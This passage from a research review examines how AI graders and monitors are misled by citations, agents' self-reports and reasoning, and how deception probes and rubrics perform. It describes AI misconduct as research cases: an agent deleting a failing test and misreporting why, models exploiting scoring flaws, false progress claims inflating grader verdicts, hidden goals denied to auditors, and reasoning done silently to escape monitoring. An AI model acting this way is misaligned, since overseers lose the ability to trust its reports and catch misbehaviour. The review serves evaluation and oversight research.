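The graders favoured diversity of sources roughly three to four times as strongly as people did. They may have been responding to the variety of names in the text, since they couldn't check whether the extra sources were any good. The graders disagreed about the total number of citations, so replacing one grader with another could change how many citations a policy learns to produce.

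Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 comparisons from a second dataset, ResearchQA. Some of its responses had citation numbers with no entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches was associated with a 10.1-percentage-point drop (95% confidence interval 3 to 17) in the chance that people chose the response. The sample is small, and all the responses came from the same two models. The mismatches had no statistically significant association with the choices of any of the four AI graders, even though finding a mismatch requires only the response.

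When the researchers deliberately shuffled the words in reference titles or changed the publication years, the graders became less likely to choose a response, by 6 to 20 points. Wrong years in the past reduced a response's chances more than years in the future, even though future years are obviously impossible. Swapping the web addresses between references, which would send readers to the wrong papers, reduced its chances by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two graders. This pattern would be strange if the graders were judging whether references are valid.

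### Why the two studies disagree about number

Miroyan and colleagues' citation count doesn't separate diversity of sources from repetition. Hou and colleagues held diversity constant, so extra citations in their analysis will often repeat sources that the response has already cited. A preference for seeing several sources, but not the same one after every sentence, could explain both results.

The number of citations may also have reflected different things in the two tasks. In SciArena, both systems worked from the same retrieved documents, but in Search Arena each system did its own search, so more citations could be a sign that it had searched more thoroughly. One system, sonar-pro, won 63.9% of its comparisons on average with a large search setting and 57.6% with a medium one.

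The raters differed too. Search Arena's raters were visitors from 136 countries who could ask about anything, and fewer than a fifth of their questions were simple factual lookups. SciArena's raters were researchers, who read reference lists as part of their work and may be harder to impress with many citations.

Neither study can separate these explanations. Hou and colleagues also didn't measure whether the sources supported the claims, so their results don't show that researchers would have noticed the irrelevant citations that Search Arena's visitors seem to have rewarded. An experiment could settle this by adding irrelevant citations to randomly chosen responses and showing the responses to both groups.

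### Fake citations and AI graders

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of authority bias, the tendency to trust a statement because of who supposedly made it. They had a language model add an invented citation to one answer in each of 150 pairs, then counted how often a grader kept its original verdict. ChatGPT kept 66% of its verdicts after the citation was added, compared with 91% when it repeated the comparison without the citation. GPT-4 Turbo kept 85% and 86%, so the citations had hardly any effect on it. Invented books and quotations swayed the graders more than invented web addresses.

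In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) repeated the test with six newer graders, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B. The graders kept 71% of their verdicts, and 89% of the verdicts that changed moved away from the answer with the invented citation. The 71% alone looks like no progress because a count of changed verdicts doesn't show their direction. This may also explain why Lukassen and colleagues found that graders' reactions to citations had not weakened.

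A grader that moves away from an invented citation may be detecting that it is fake, which is sensible, or penalizing citations in general, which is overcorrection. A test with only fake citations can't distinguish the two.

Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) compared real and invented citations in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*. They tested how models responded to claims, not how models graded answers. Attaching an invented citation to a true claim raised the error rate of all seven models by 3 to 22 percentage points. Real citations also raised it for six of the seven, by up to 16 points. Some of the real citations were unrelated to the claim, so some of the models' suspicion was justified. The journal's prestige made almost no difference, which suggests that the models were reacting to the presence of a citation rather than to the source's standing.

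Invented citations can still lead newer graders to choose wrong answers. Yin and colleagues rewrote wrong answers to include fabricated studies, institution names and scholarly jargon, and left the correct answers plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is close to chance. All three scored above 92% when the wrong answers only sounded confident. Both tests drew on the same benchmark, so the false authority probably caused most of the difference.

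The type of question may explain why Casu and colleagues saw graders move the other way, since they used general preference data and Yin and colleagues asked factual questions. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found the same split among models that reason before they judge. These models stayed fairly stable on preference data but deferred more to invented authority on factual questions. On one chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 started with the correct verdict, then abandoned it in favour of cited misinformation. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* suggests that reasoning helps against biases in general, but a grader that is unsure of the facts can still reason its way into trusting an invented expert.

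Yin and colleagues found that warning the graders about authority cues in advance raised their scores to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while asking Claude to review its verdict afterwards corrected only 28. When reviewing, Claude typically recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim was false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

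A grader's written explanation may not reveal that an illegitimate cue affected its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labelling a response as an expert's work shifted verdicts towards it, but the explanations almost never mentioned the label. In examples from Ye and colleagues, by contrast, graders gave a fake citation as a reason for their choice.

### Rewarding support that the evaluator has checked

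Naboulsi's study suggests that a reward for citations alone might encourage models to add more of them. Naboulsi fitted a simple preference model to output from one family of language models and tested it on another. The preference model could detect only surface features of citations, such as their number and format. In 86% of pairs, it preferred the fully trained model's output to that of the base model, which had only been pretrained. When the two outputs had the same number of citations, the preference almost disappeared.

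The trained models that cited more also fabricated more citations. On questions that didn't ask for citations, an estimated 34% of their responses contained a fabricated one. Asking for a longer answer raised this to 45%, and asking for at least two academic citations raised it to 74%. Ordinary users would see lower rates, because a third of the questions were designed to have no correct citation.

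The study doesn't show that rewards caused the fabrication. Most of the increase appeared after finetuning on example replies, before any training on preferences. A model that has learned to follow instructions may invent a source simply because the user asked for one. But an evaluator that rewards the number of citations wouldn't discourage this.

An evaluator should therefore reward a citation only after opening the source and confirming that it supports the claim. If the source may be out of date, the evaluator should also check whether it still holds. Even checked citations shouldn't each earn points, because a policy could then gain points by citing sources for claims that nobody doubts. A better measure is how many of the claims that need support have it. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, offer some evidence on which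 claims need support. They asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences should have a citation, and participants chose medical statements over each of seven other categories in 57% to 76% of the comparisons.

Some sources will be behind a paywall or missing from every database. The evaluator should treat these as unverified and give them no credit, but it shouldn't penalize them as fabrications. Naboulsi checked 60 citations that the web-searching model had called fabricated, and the model was right about only 48.

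An evaluator that can't open sources can still penalize a reference list that doesn't match the text. But it should give no credit for the citations, because it can't tell real sources from invented ones.

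## An AI system's own account of its reasoning

An AI agent's account of its own work is harder to check than a citation. A grader can compare a citation with the cited source, which the agent didn't write, but some of the agent's account describes things that no other record contains.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. The agent deletes a failing test, reruns the others and writes, "All tests now pass. I removed one because it duplicated another." It explains each step patiently along the way. An evaluator could draw on three things in this account:

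- Some statements are claims about the record. The evaluator can run the tests itself and compare the deleted test with the one it supposedly duplicated.
- The stated reason for the deletion is a report of intent. The record shows that the agent deleted the test, but not whether it was tidying up or hiding a failure.
- The patient tone is the manner of narration. An agent can describe a bad change as patiently as a good one.

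An evaluator should credit the claims it has checked, and it has no reason to reward how the system presents them. Reports of intent are the difficult part because they can be the best evidence of misconduct, but often there is nothing to check them against.

### Why developers want monitors to read reasoning

Deleting a duplicate test can look exactly like deleting an inconvenient one in an action log. If the agent's reasoning includes the sentence "this test will expose the bug, so I'll delete it", a monitor that reads the reasoning can tell the two apart. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI developers and safety institutes, gives two reasons to expect such sentences in an agent's reasoning.

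A model sometimes has to write its reasoning down. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and a result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it out and reads it back. A long enough chain of consecutive steps therefore has to pass through the written text. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human language.

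The other reason is that models often write out what they are doing even when the task doesn't require it. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how they were scored.

In the simplest way of training reasoning models, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so nothing directly rewards the reasoning for looking good. The reasoning may then contain intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

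An open statement of bad intent is much stronger evidence of misconduct than its absence is of innocence. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are misconduct, that the agent openly states the misconduct in its reasoning in 60% of those cases, and that a monitor misreads the reasoning as containing such a statement in 0.1% of innocent cases. Finding a statement raises the probability of misconduct from 1% to 86%, while finding none lowers it only to 0.4%. If the agent states the misconduct in just 10% of those cases, finding none lowers the probability only to 0.9%.

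Korbak and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about tasks that a model can do without writing down its reasoning. Reading the reasoning can catch some misbehaviour on those tasks, but innocent-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety. A monitor should therefore treat an admission as strong evidence against an agent and an innocent explanation as only slight evidence in its favour.

### Graders accept false claims of progress

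Graders also read agents' reasoning, usually to decide whether an agent completed its task. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how much this text can change the verdict when the work stays the same.

The researchers used 800 transcripts of AI agents doing tasks on websites, such as booking a room or finding a product. Each transcript contained the agent's actions, its reasoning and what it saw on the screen at every step. The researchers had a language model rewrite the reasoning but left the actions and screens unchanged. Nine graders then judged whether the agent had completed the task. The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of failed tasks that a grader marks as successful.

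Rewriting only the style of the reasoning, for example to sound more competent, typically raised the false positive rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. Adding false claims of progress raised it by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and the small open model GLM-4.1V, a relative increase of 70% to 100%.

In one task, the user wanted to check in on 30 March, but the agent clicked 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the error when given the original reasoning, but it marked the task as a success when the reasoning was rewritten to say that the agent had selected the right date.

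Unlike the graders in the earlier citation tests, who often could not open the sources, these graders were given the evidence. They might have misread the screenshots, so the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions. False claims of progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots. Difficulty reading images can therefore explain only part of the effect.

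The two sets of figures do not fully separate the effect of style from the effect of claims. The style rewrites were meant to add no new information, but in one published example the confident version also includes a claim that the agent's search settings are correct. Some of the 5 to 10 points may come from such added claims.

Strong graders were more resistant to the rewritten reasoning, but it still affected them. When it blamed invented problems with the website, o4-mini's false positive rate rose by 7.5 points, more than doubling, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose by 7.8 points, an increase of about half. A grader's accuracy on the original transcripts did not predict its resistance, as several graders with similar accuracy reacted very differently to the rewrites.

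The researchers also tried warning the graders not to trust the agent's reasoning. The table shows how much false claims of progress raised the false positive rate, in percentage points.

| Grader | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |

The warning helped every grader in the table, but graders that became harder to mislead also recognized fewer of the tasks that agents had really completed. Removing the reasoning altogether also reduced the share of real successes that o4-mini recognized, by about 13 points. The researchers suggest that graders need the reasoning to work out what some actions were for. A click on an unlabelled button, for instance, may make little sense without it.

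They conclude that these remedies mostly make graders stricter rather than better at telling real progress from invented progress. Any grader can lower its false positive rate by failing more agents, so a developer has to measure false negatives too. A better remedy would have the grader check each claim against the screens and actions it can already see.

These figures measure how easily the graders can be misled, not how often agents mislead them in practice. A model wrote the false claims for the experiment, and most of the graders date from 2024 and 2025. However, a smaller experiment used reasoning that agents wrote themselves. Two agents built on the same model each attempted 50 web tasks, one told to report problems plainly and the other told to play them down. They completed nearly the same number of tasks, but GPT-4o overestimated the second agent's success rate by 22.9 points and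 GLM-4.1V by 19.6.

### Sincere reasoning can mislead a monitor

Checking claims against the record would not catch every kind of misleading reasoning, because an argument can get all the facts right and still be bad. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) studies motivated reasoning, which starts from a desired conclusion, emphasizes whatever supports it and plays down the rest.

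Researchers used reinforcement learning to give copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, a particular tendency. For example, one copy learned to prefer an immediate payoff to a larger, later one, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The researchers then gave each copy written principles that called for the opposite behaviour and asked it to reason through them before answering.

As training went on, the models followed the principles less often and increasingly reinterpreted them to justify what they had learned to do. In one case, the principles favoured the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate benefit, partly on the grounds that the later one might not be needed in a year.

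To measure the effect on a monitor, Howe and Carroll had an untrained copy of the same small model judge each response twice, first with only the principles and the final answer, then with the reasoning as well. They counted the violations that the monitor caught without the reasoning but approved after reading it. This number rose during training in every setting they studied.

The rise is in a count rather than a rate, and the models broke their principles more often as training went on, so the monitor had more violations to misjudge. The count also excludes any violations that the monitor missed when it saw only the answer but caught once it saw the reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that seeing the reasoning can change a correct verdict to a wrong one, but not that the monitor would do better overall without it.

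Using a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, almost eliminated the problem. At most two of about 60 responses changed a correct verdict into a wrong one, however long training had lasted. Howe and Carroll doubt that this is a complete solution, because developers often use small monitors to save time and money. Passing doubtful cases from a small monitor to a larger one may not help either, because a small monitor that accepts the argument won't flag the case as doubtful.

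UK AISI more recently described one frontier agent monitoring another, which suggests that small monitors may now be less common for agents. But the monitored models are stronger too, and Howe and Carroll say it is unclear whether a monitor can detect motivated reasoning in a frontier model of similar size. They tested only one small model, which they trained entirely on the unwanted tendency, something no developer would do on purpose, and they ran each experiment once.

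Their work also separates two properties of reasoning. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and genuine, in their terms, if that process was not steered towards a conclusion chosen beforehand. A model could therefore faithfully write down a biased argument that led to its answer. An evaluator that could confirm an agent had sincerely reported its intentions would still need to judge whether the agent's argument was good.

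### Models that review their own work

Some developers ask an agent to judge its own work, such as whether its changes to a program are ready to merge. The verdict is then another account the agent gives of itself. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) found that models judge the same work more leniently when it appears to be their own.

The researchers had a language model rate the same piece of work in two positions. In one version, the work appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the other, it appeared in one of the model's own turns, either an earlier one or the one in which the model gave its rating. Any consistent difference in the ratings therefore came from the way they presented the work.

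They tested ten models, and all of them showed the bias in at least some settings. One test used software patches, which are small changes meant to fix a bug, and automatic tests determined which patches worked. In a new conversation, a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. That figure fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. (Researchers call this measure AUROC. Guessing would give 50%.)

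The model became worse at telling working patches from faulty ones when it had just written them. Writing a patch might give it knowledge that a new reader lacks, which could justify a different rating, but that knowledge should have made it better at telling them apart. Subtracting a fixed amount from every rating wouldn't solve the problem, because the ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones.

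The bias also affected judgments about safety. The researchers planted comments in some programs that encouraged the model to write insecure code, and kept only the cases where it did. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the insecure patch when the patch was in its own turn. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

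Telling a model that it had written the work made little difference to its ratings. When the work stayed in the user's turn, average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10 between prompts that named the model itself as the author, named another model or named no author. The work's position in the conversation, which is irrelevant to whether a patch works, affected ratings far more than any statement about who wrote it.

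The effect is also easy to miss because developers often test a monitor on stored examples that people or other models produced. When Khullar and colleagues placed another model's patches in the monitor's own turn, its score for separating working patches from faulty ones stayed at 99%. A developer who ran only that test would overestimate how well the monitor reviews its own patches.

In these experiments, the remedy was to move the work into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. This takes more compute, because the model has to process the material again. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in agents that work for hours is unknown.

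### The conditions for relying on reasoning are weakening

Even a careful monitor can learn only from the reasoning that a model writes. UK AISI defines monitorability as how well we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how this kind of oversight was likely to change. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. Its December report found that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated", as Taylor and colleagues put it.

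One of these changes is that models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reported the institute's results on maths problems that models had to solve without any written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes.

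This weakens the argument that a model has to write out its reasoning on difficult tasks. If a model can plan more without writing, its written reasoning is likely to mention a smaller share of any misconduct. In the earlier example, when that share fell from 60% to 10%, innocent-looking reasoning became almost useless as evidence. An open admission would still raise the probability of misconduct from 1% to 50%, so a monitor would still have good reason to read the reasoning.

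A long project with many tools and changing information may still require written plans, even if a maths problem does not. Korbak and colleagues think extended reasoning is probably necessary for harms that require planning ahead and avoiding detection, but not for every dangerous action. They leave open whether the most serious harms need it.

Training can also make reasoning less informative. Rewarding reasoning that looks sensible or harmless can produce more of that reasoning without improving behaviour, just as rewarding length can produce longer answers that are no better. This may do more damage than padding, because the monitor could lose its best evidence of bad intent.

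Training can put pressure on a model's reasoning indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that people who see a model's reasoning while rating its answers may be influenced by it, and a reward model trained on those ratings can pass that influence on to the model being trained. Training only the final answers to look good may also change the reasoning, since largely the same network writes both. According to *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), training has accidentally put pressure on the reasoning of frontier models in numerous incidents.

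Korbak and colleagues think training a model's reasoning may sometimes be justified, because it might make models reason more safely. They would consider accepting a small loss of monitorability if behaviour improved dramatically. But the developer would then have to treat the loss as a real drawback, and good-looking reasoning as weaker evidence than before.

### Reading activations instead

A monitor that reads activations might avoid the problem, since it doesn't have to rely on what the agent says. Such monitors usually use a probe, the kind of small classifier described earlier. But a deception probe is trained on examples of honest and deceptive responses, so it may learn to detect features that merely accompany deception in those examples.

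In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on AI deception and similar behaviour, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two probes from earlier research for this fault. They collected responses that look deceptive but deceive nobody. In one, a user asks for sarcasm and the model calls the Mona Lisa an unknown masterpiece. In others, the model plays a game in which every answer must be wrong, plays an actor rehearsing a student's made-up excuse, or translates a fictional employee's lie into Spanish.

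All these responses were honest in context, so a good deception probe should not have flagged them, but the probes often had high false positive rates. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes seem to respond to surface cues and framing rather than to an intent to deceive.

How much this matters depends on where a developer uses the probe. A probe that reacts to any false or deceptive-sounding text might be useful for watching a coding agent, which has little innocent reason to write such text. But it would raise constant false alarms if a novelist used the same model to write dialogue.

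Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to build better probes by narrowing the target and broadening the training data. Their probes target knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false, rather than intent. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of sources. A reader can usually tell from the transcript alone whether a statement is false, as when a model misreports the result a tool has just returned. The researchers included equal numbers of honest and false examples and controlled for transcript length, so that the probes couldn't simply learn to flag longer transcripts.

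The researchers tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some cases, a hidden one that the user hadn't requested. After each step, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They then added a prewritten "yes" or "no" and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. Because the answers were the same for every agent, how well an agent explained itself in reply could not affect the scores.

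On two collections of tasks, the best probes separated harmful steps from innocent ones with AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0%, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors that read the agents' actions as text. These small gaps can matter more when a developer allows few false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe on one large agent caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor built on another large model, Kimi K3. The text monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that probes are better than monitors that read it.

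The probes also worked on some lies that no reader could detect from the text. The researchers tested them on eight models finetuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another. The probes separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the models, and 83%, 81% and 63% on the other three.

A simpler method did about as well on this test: asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, then comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting a lie and to denying it. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for one of the best types of probe. A model's probabilities can therefore contain much of the same information even when it writes a denial.

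Broader training may not have solved the problem Gupta and colleagues found. The main evaluations covered sabotage, answers given under pressure, political questions and hidden goals, but not sarcasm or recital. Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives may still be a challenge in real use. Even a false positive rate of 1% would mean 10,000 false alarms for every million innocent steps.

A model's beliefs can also depend on the role it is playing. One of the eight models recommended a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers who asked about renting computer chips, and denied doing so, but it behaved normally with users on the free plan. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, in its role as an assistant to free users, the model might be said to believe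 it had no hidden goal. An auditor who tested it only in that role would probably miss the goal.

Motivated reasoning presents a similar difficulty. A model that has come to accept its own bad argument can defend a harmful action without saying anything it believes to be false, so a probe for knowing falsehoods would have nothing to detect.

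## How to state which cues an evaluator may use

Choices between responses can't tell an evaluator which cues are legitimate. Suppose that in a preference dataset every answer that explains itself is long, and every answer that doesn't is short. A reward model scores them with

r = a × (explains) + b × (long)

where each bracket is 1 or 0. If people choose the long, explanatory answers 77% of the time, the fit sets a + b to about 1.2, but any split between a and b fits equally well. A model that gives all the credit to explanation makes the same predictions as one that gives it all to length. The two disagree about long answers that explain nothing, which the dataset doesn't contain and a policy can easily write.

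Most real datasets are less extreme, but Lamparth and colleagues note that many reward functions still fit the same preferences. Someone has to state what the evaluation is for. In the example, that statement would set b to zero.

### One rule in five forms

A developer who doesn't want to pay for filler in answers about loans could write the rule down in at least five ways:

| Form | The rule about filler |
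|---|---|
| Feature list | Wanted: helpfulness. Unwanted: length. |
| Equal-score pair | An answer must score the same with and without a repeated paragraph. |
| Required ordering | Complete and concise ranks first, then complete and padded, then incomplete. |
| Rubric | Three points for explaining the interest, one point off for repetition. |
| Limited view | The grader reads a list of the answer's distinct claims instead of its text. |

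Equal-score pairs are easy to test automatically, but an evaluator that gave every response the same score would pass all of them. They are also slightly too strict here, because they rule out even a small penalty for filler.

An ordering allows that penalty and still keeps a padded correct answer above a wrong one. But it doesn't specify how far apart the scores should be, and for hedged answers those gaps determine when a policy gains by admitting doubt. The number of pairs to rank also grows quickly with the number of cues. Four cues, each present or absent, give 16 versions of an answer and 120 pairs. Some pairs have no obvious order, such as a correct answer without a source and a partly wrong one with a good source.

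Hiding information from an evaluator works well when the evaluator has no legitimate use for it, as with the name of the model that wrote a response, but badly when the same text contains both useful and misleading information. For example, hiding agents' reasoning from graders made one grader miss more of the tasks that the agents had completed. Replacing an explanation with a list of its claims causes a similar problem, because the evaluator can't judge whether the explanation is clear, and the model that compiles the list may leave out an important exception.

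### Why a flat list of banned cues fails

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used a feature list to audit a reward model. They had GPT-4 Turbo label 19 features in a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the target features, the values that training should teach. The other 17 were spoiler features, which a reward model may learn by accident.

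They then fitted a regression to the reward model's scores:

score = baseline for the prompt + Σ β × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0) + error

Each β, which they call a feature's imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other features stay the same. Training on the dataset raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. This suggests that training moved the reward away from style and towards an intended value.

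The paper's two-column list has no place for a property that matters but wasn't one of the two stated goals. It classes eloquence and positive sentiment as spoilers, yet the paper also counts them among the "desirable traits" that the reward model learned to favour. It also classes breaking someone's privacy as a spoiler, though a reward model has good reason to penalize it.

Adding columns would not be enough, because a cue's legitimacy can change with the prompt. For example, the ability to refuse is another of the 17 spoilers, but refusing is right when a user wants to poison a neighbour and wrong when a user wants to get rid of rats.

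It also matters whether a cue raises the score itself or only correlates with something that does. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI graders marked six sets of answers to the same questions. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with a typical rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for every grader. But the three sets that averaged about 520 characters per answer had a mean score of 0.868, while the three that averaged about 230 had a mean of 0.875. The graders were probably rewarding coverage of the required points, which made answers both longer and better, rather than length itself. A developer who banned length as a cue and forced the correlation to zero would have penalized complete answers.

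A rule about a cue has to specify which requests it applies to and what the evaluator may take the cue as evidence of, so an entry such as "length: unwanted" is too short.

### Rubrics reward what they can list

A rubric can contain such conditions because someone can write a new one for each prompt. It is a list of weighted criteria that an AI grader marks as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual reward:

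R = (weight of wanted properties present + weight of unwanted properties absent) / total weight

They trained small language models on medical and scientific questions with rewards of this kind. Then they classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts to see what the rubrics rewarded. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that forbid something or require the grader to check whether claims are true made up 8.6%. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

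The imbalance arises because a doctor can list the facts that a good answer should mention, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead.

Training raised the share of presence criteria that responses satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Longer responses tended to satisfy more of the presence criteria but not more of the others. These correlations don't prove that the weights caused the padding, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this by changing the weights.

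Three frontier models then compared the medical answers of one trained policy with those of the model it started from. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. The graders may dislike long answers when they have no rubric, but that would explain the drop in conciseness more easily than the drop in factual correctness.

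That policy had trained with a strong grader, gpt-oss-120b. A second problem appeared with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met, the share that all three frontier models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was accepting a response that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. Rubric writers could avoid some of these mistakes by splitting such criteria.

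*Eat Your Precision* (2026) lets its grader raise the weight of an "avoid" criterion until violating it loses at least as many points as a response could gain by adding more content. Suppose a rubric gives 2 points for each of five facts and 1 point for containing no false statements. A short answer with three facts and no false statements scores (6 + 1)/11, or 0.64. A longer one with all five facts and one false statement scores 10/11, or 0.91. If avoiding false statements is worth 10 points instead, the short answer scores 0.80 and the long one 0.50.

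Better criteria may also help. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells rubric writers to ask whether each part of a response advances the task and whether the causal links between parts hold, rather than produce a mere checklist of what the response mentions. These criteria are harder to satisfy by adding a sentence, but they leave more to the grader's judgement.

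Rubric rewards don't always produce longer answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a policy trained on a health rubric averaged 364 tokens per answer, compared with 683 for the original model. The paper warns that shorter answers could still contain other shortcuts.

### A specification for a medical question

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) combines criteria for each prompt with general instructions to the grader. The grader must not reward length, headings or confident wording by themselves, and extra content counts only if it is correct, relevant and not redundant. A rubric can still require exactly three bullet points if the user asked for three. The same approach can cover all four cues.

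Suppose an adult writes, "I took ibuprofen for a headache an hour ago and it still hurts. Can I take paracetamol too?" (Americans know paracetamol as acetaminophen.) The purpose of the evaluation is to reward answers that help this person decide safely. A good answer needs four facts:

- Most adults can take the two drugs together.
- The usual limit for paracetamol is 4 grams in 24 hours.
- Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, which counts towards that limit.
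- Someone with liver disease should ask a doctor or pharmacist first.

Each fact earns 2 points. The specification then sets out how each cue may affect the score.

| Cue | What changes the score | What earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 1 point off for repetition or irrelevant material | Word count and headings |
| Hedging | An exception that changes what the user should do counts as a needed fact | General disclaimers, and words such as "definitely" |
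| Citations | 1 point if the grader opens a source and it supports the dose limit | A source that the grader can't find or open |
| Stated reasoning | A false reason counts as a false statement | Claims such as "I checked the guidelines" |

A false statement that could lead to harm costs 10 points, which is more than the 9 points on offer.

Answer A takes about 40 words to give all four facts and cites nothing. It scores 8.

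Answer B takes 300 words under several headings. It opens with a claim that the latest guidelines were checked. It gives the dose limit and the warning about liver disease correctly, and says that most adults can combine the drugs. It also says that the paracetamol in cold remedies is too little to count. One of its two references is a health service's page that supports the dose limit, and the grader can't find the other. The closing summary repeats the whole answer. The grader gives B 6 points for facts and 1 for the supported source, then subtracts 1 for repetition and 10 for the dangerous error about cold remedies, for a total of −4.

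A checklist that gave 2 points for each topic mentioned and 1 for citing a source would have scored B above A, 9 to 8. A flat ban on the four cues would also have been a mistake, because it would have penalized A for the exception about liver disease, which is a hedge, and B for its one good source.

If B had been right about cold remedies, it would also have scored 8, because its source would have offset its repetition. A developer who doesn't like that tie has to decide how much weight to give a checked source relative to a minute of the reader's time.

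People could also disagree about which facts belong on the list. A doctor might want to add a fifth fact, that a sudden and very severe headache needs urgent care, but someone who has the same mild headache every month might consider that padding.

### Who decides

Users know what they asked for and how they like to read, but they often can't tell whether an answer is correct. Raters often can't either, and they are usually judging answers to questions someone else asked. Revel and colleagues found that the trained reward model still scored the response raters had rejected above the one they had chosen in 26% of pairs. The model had already disagreed with the raters on most of those pairs before training on their choices, and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on only 34% of this subset. Either rater mistakes or a bias shared by the two AI models could explain these agreement rates.

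Developers can consult doctors and check sources, and in practice they write the specification. They also have a commercial reason to reward whatever brings users back. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe that there is little independent guidance on writing documents that describe how AI models should behave.

An answer can affect people who have no say in how it is rated, so someone else has to represent their interests in the specification. For example, if a user asks for a glowing review of a blender they have never used, the user and a rater may both like the invented details, but those details can mislead people who buy the blender.

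Different groups are best placed to decide different things. Users should decide how an answer reads, but the facts in it should be checked against evidence. People who treat patients should decide which facts a medical answer needs. Developers have to set the limits that protect outsiders, and they should publish those limits so that outsiders can object.

### Is quality just what people prefer?

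This division of labour assumes that quality is more than preference. A critic could deny this and argue that if people keep choosing longer answers, then longer answers are better for them, and a developer who removes the length bonus is only replacing their taste with its own. The critic is partly right, because a reader who notices that a paragraph repeats an earlier one, and likes it because repetition helps them remember, has made no mistake.

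The person who prefers answer B to answer A wants to get rid of a headache safely. They choose B because they don't know that its advice about cold remedies is wrong. If they learned this, they would presumably switch to A, even though they would still want the same thing. Their choice is therefore poor evidence of what they want, and a critic who cares about preferences should want the evaluator to check the facts. This reply doesn't work when the choice doesn't depend on any facts.

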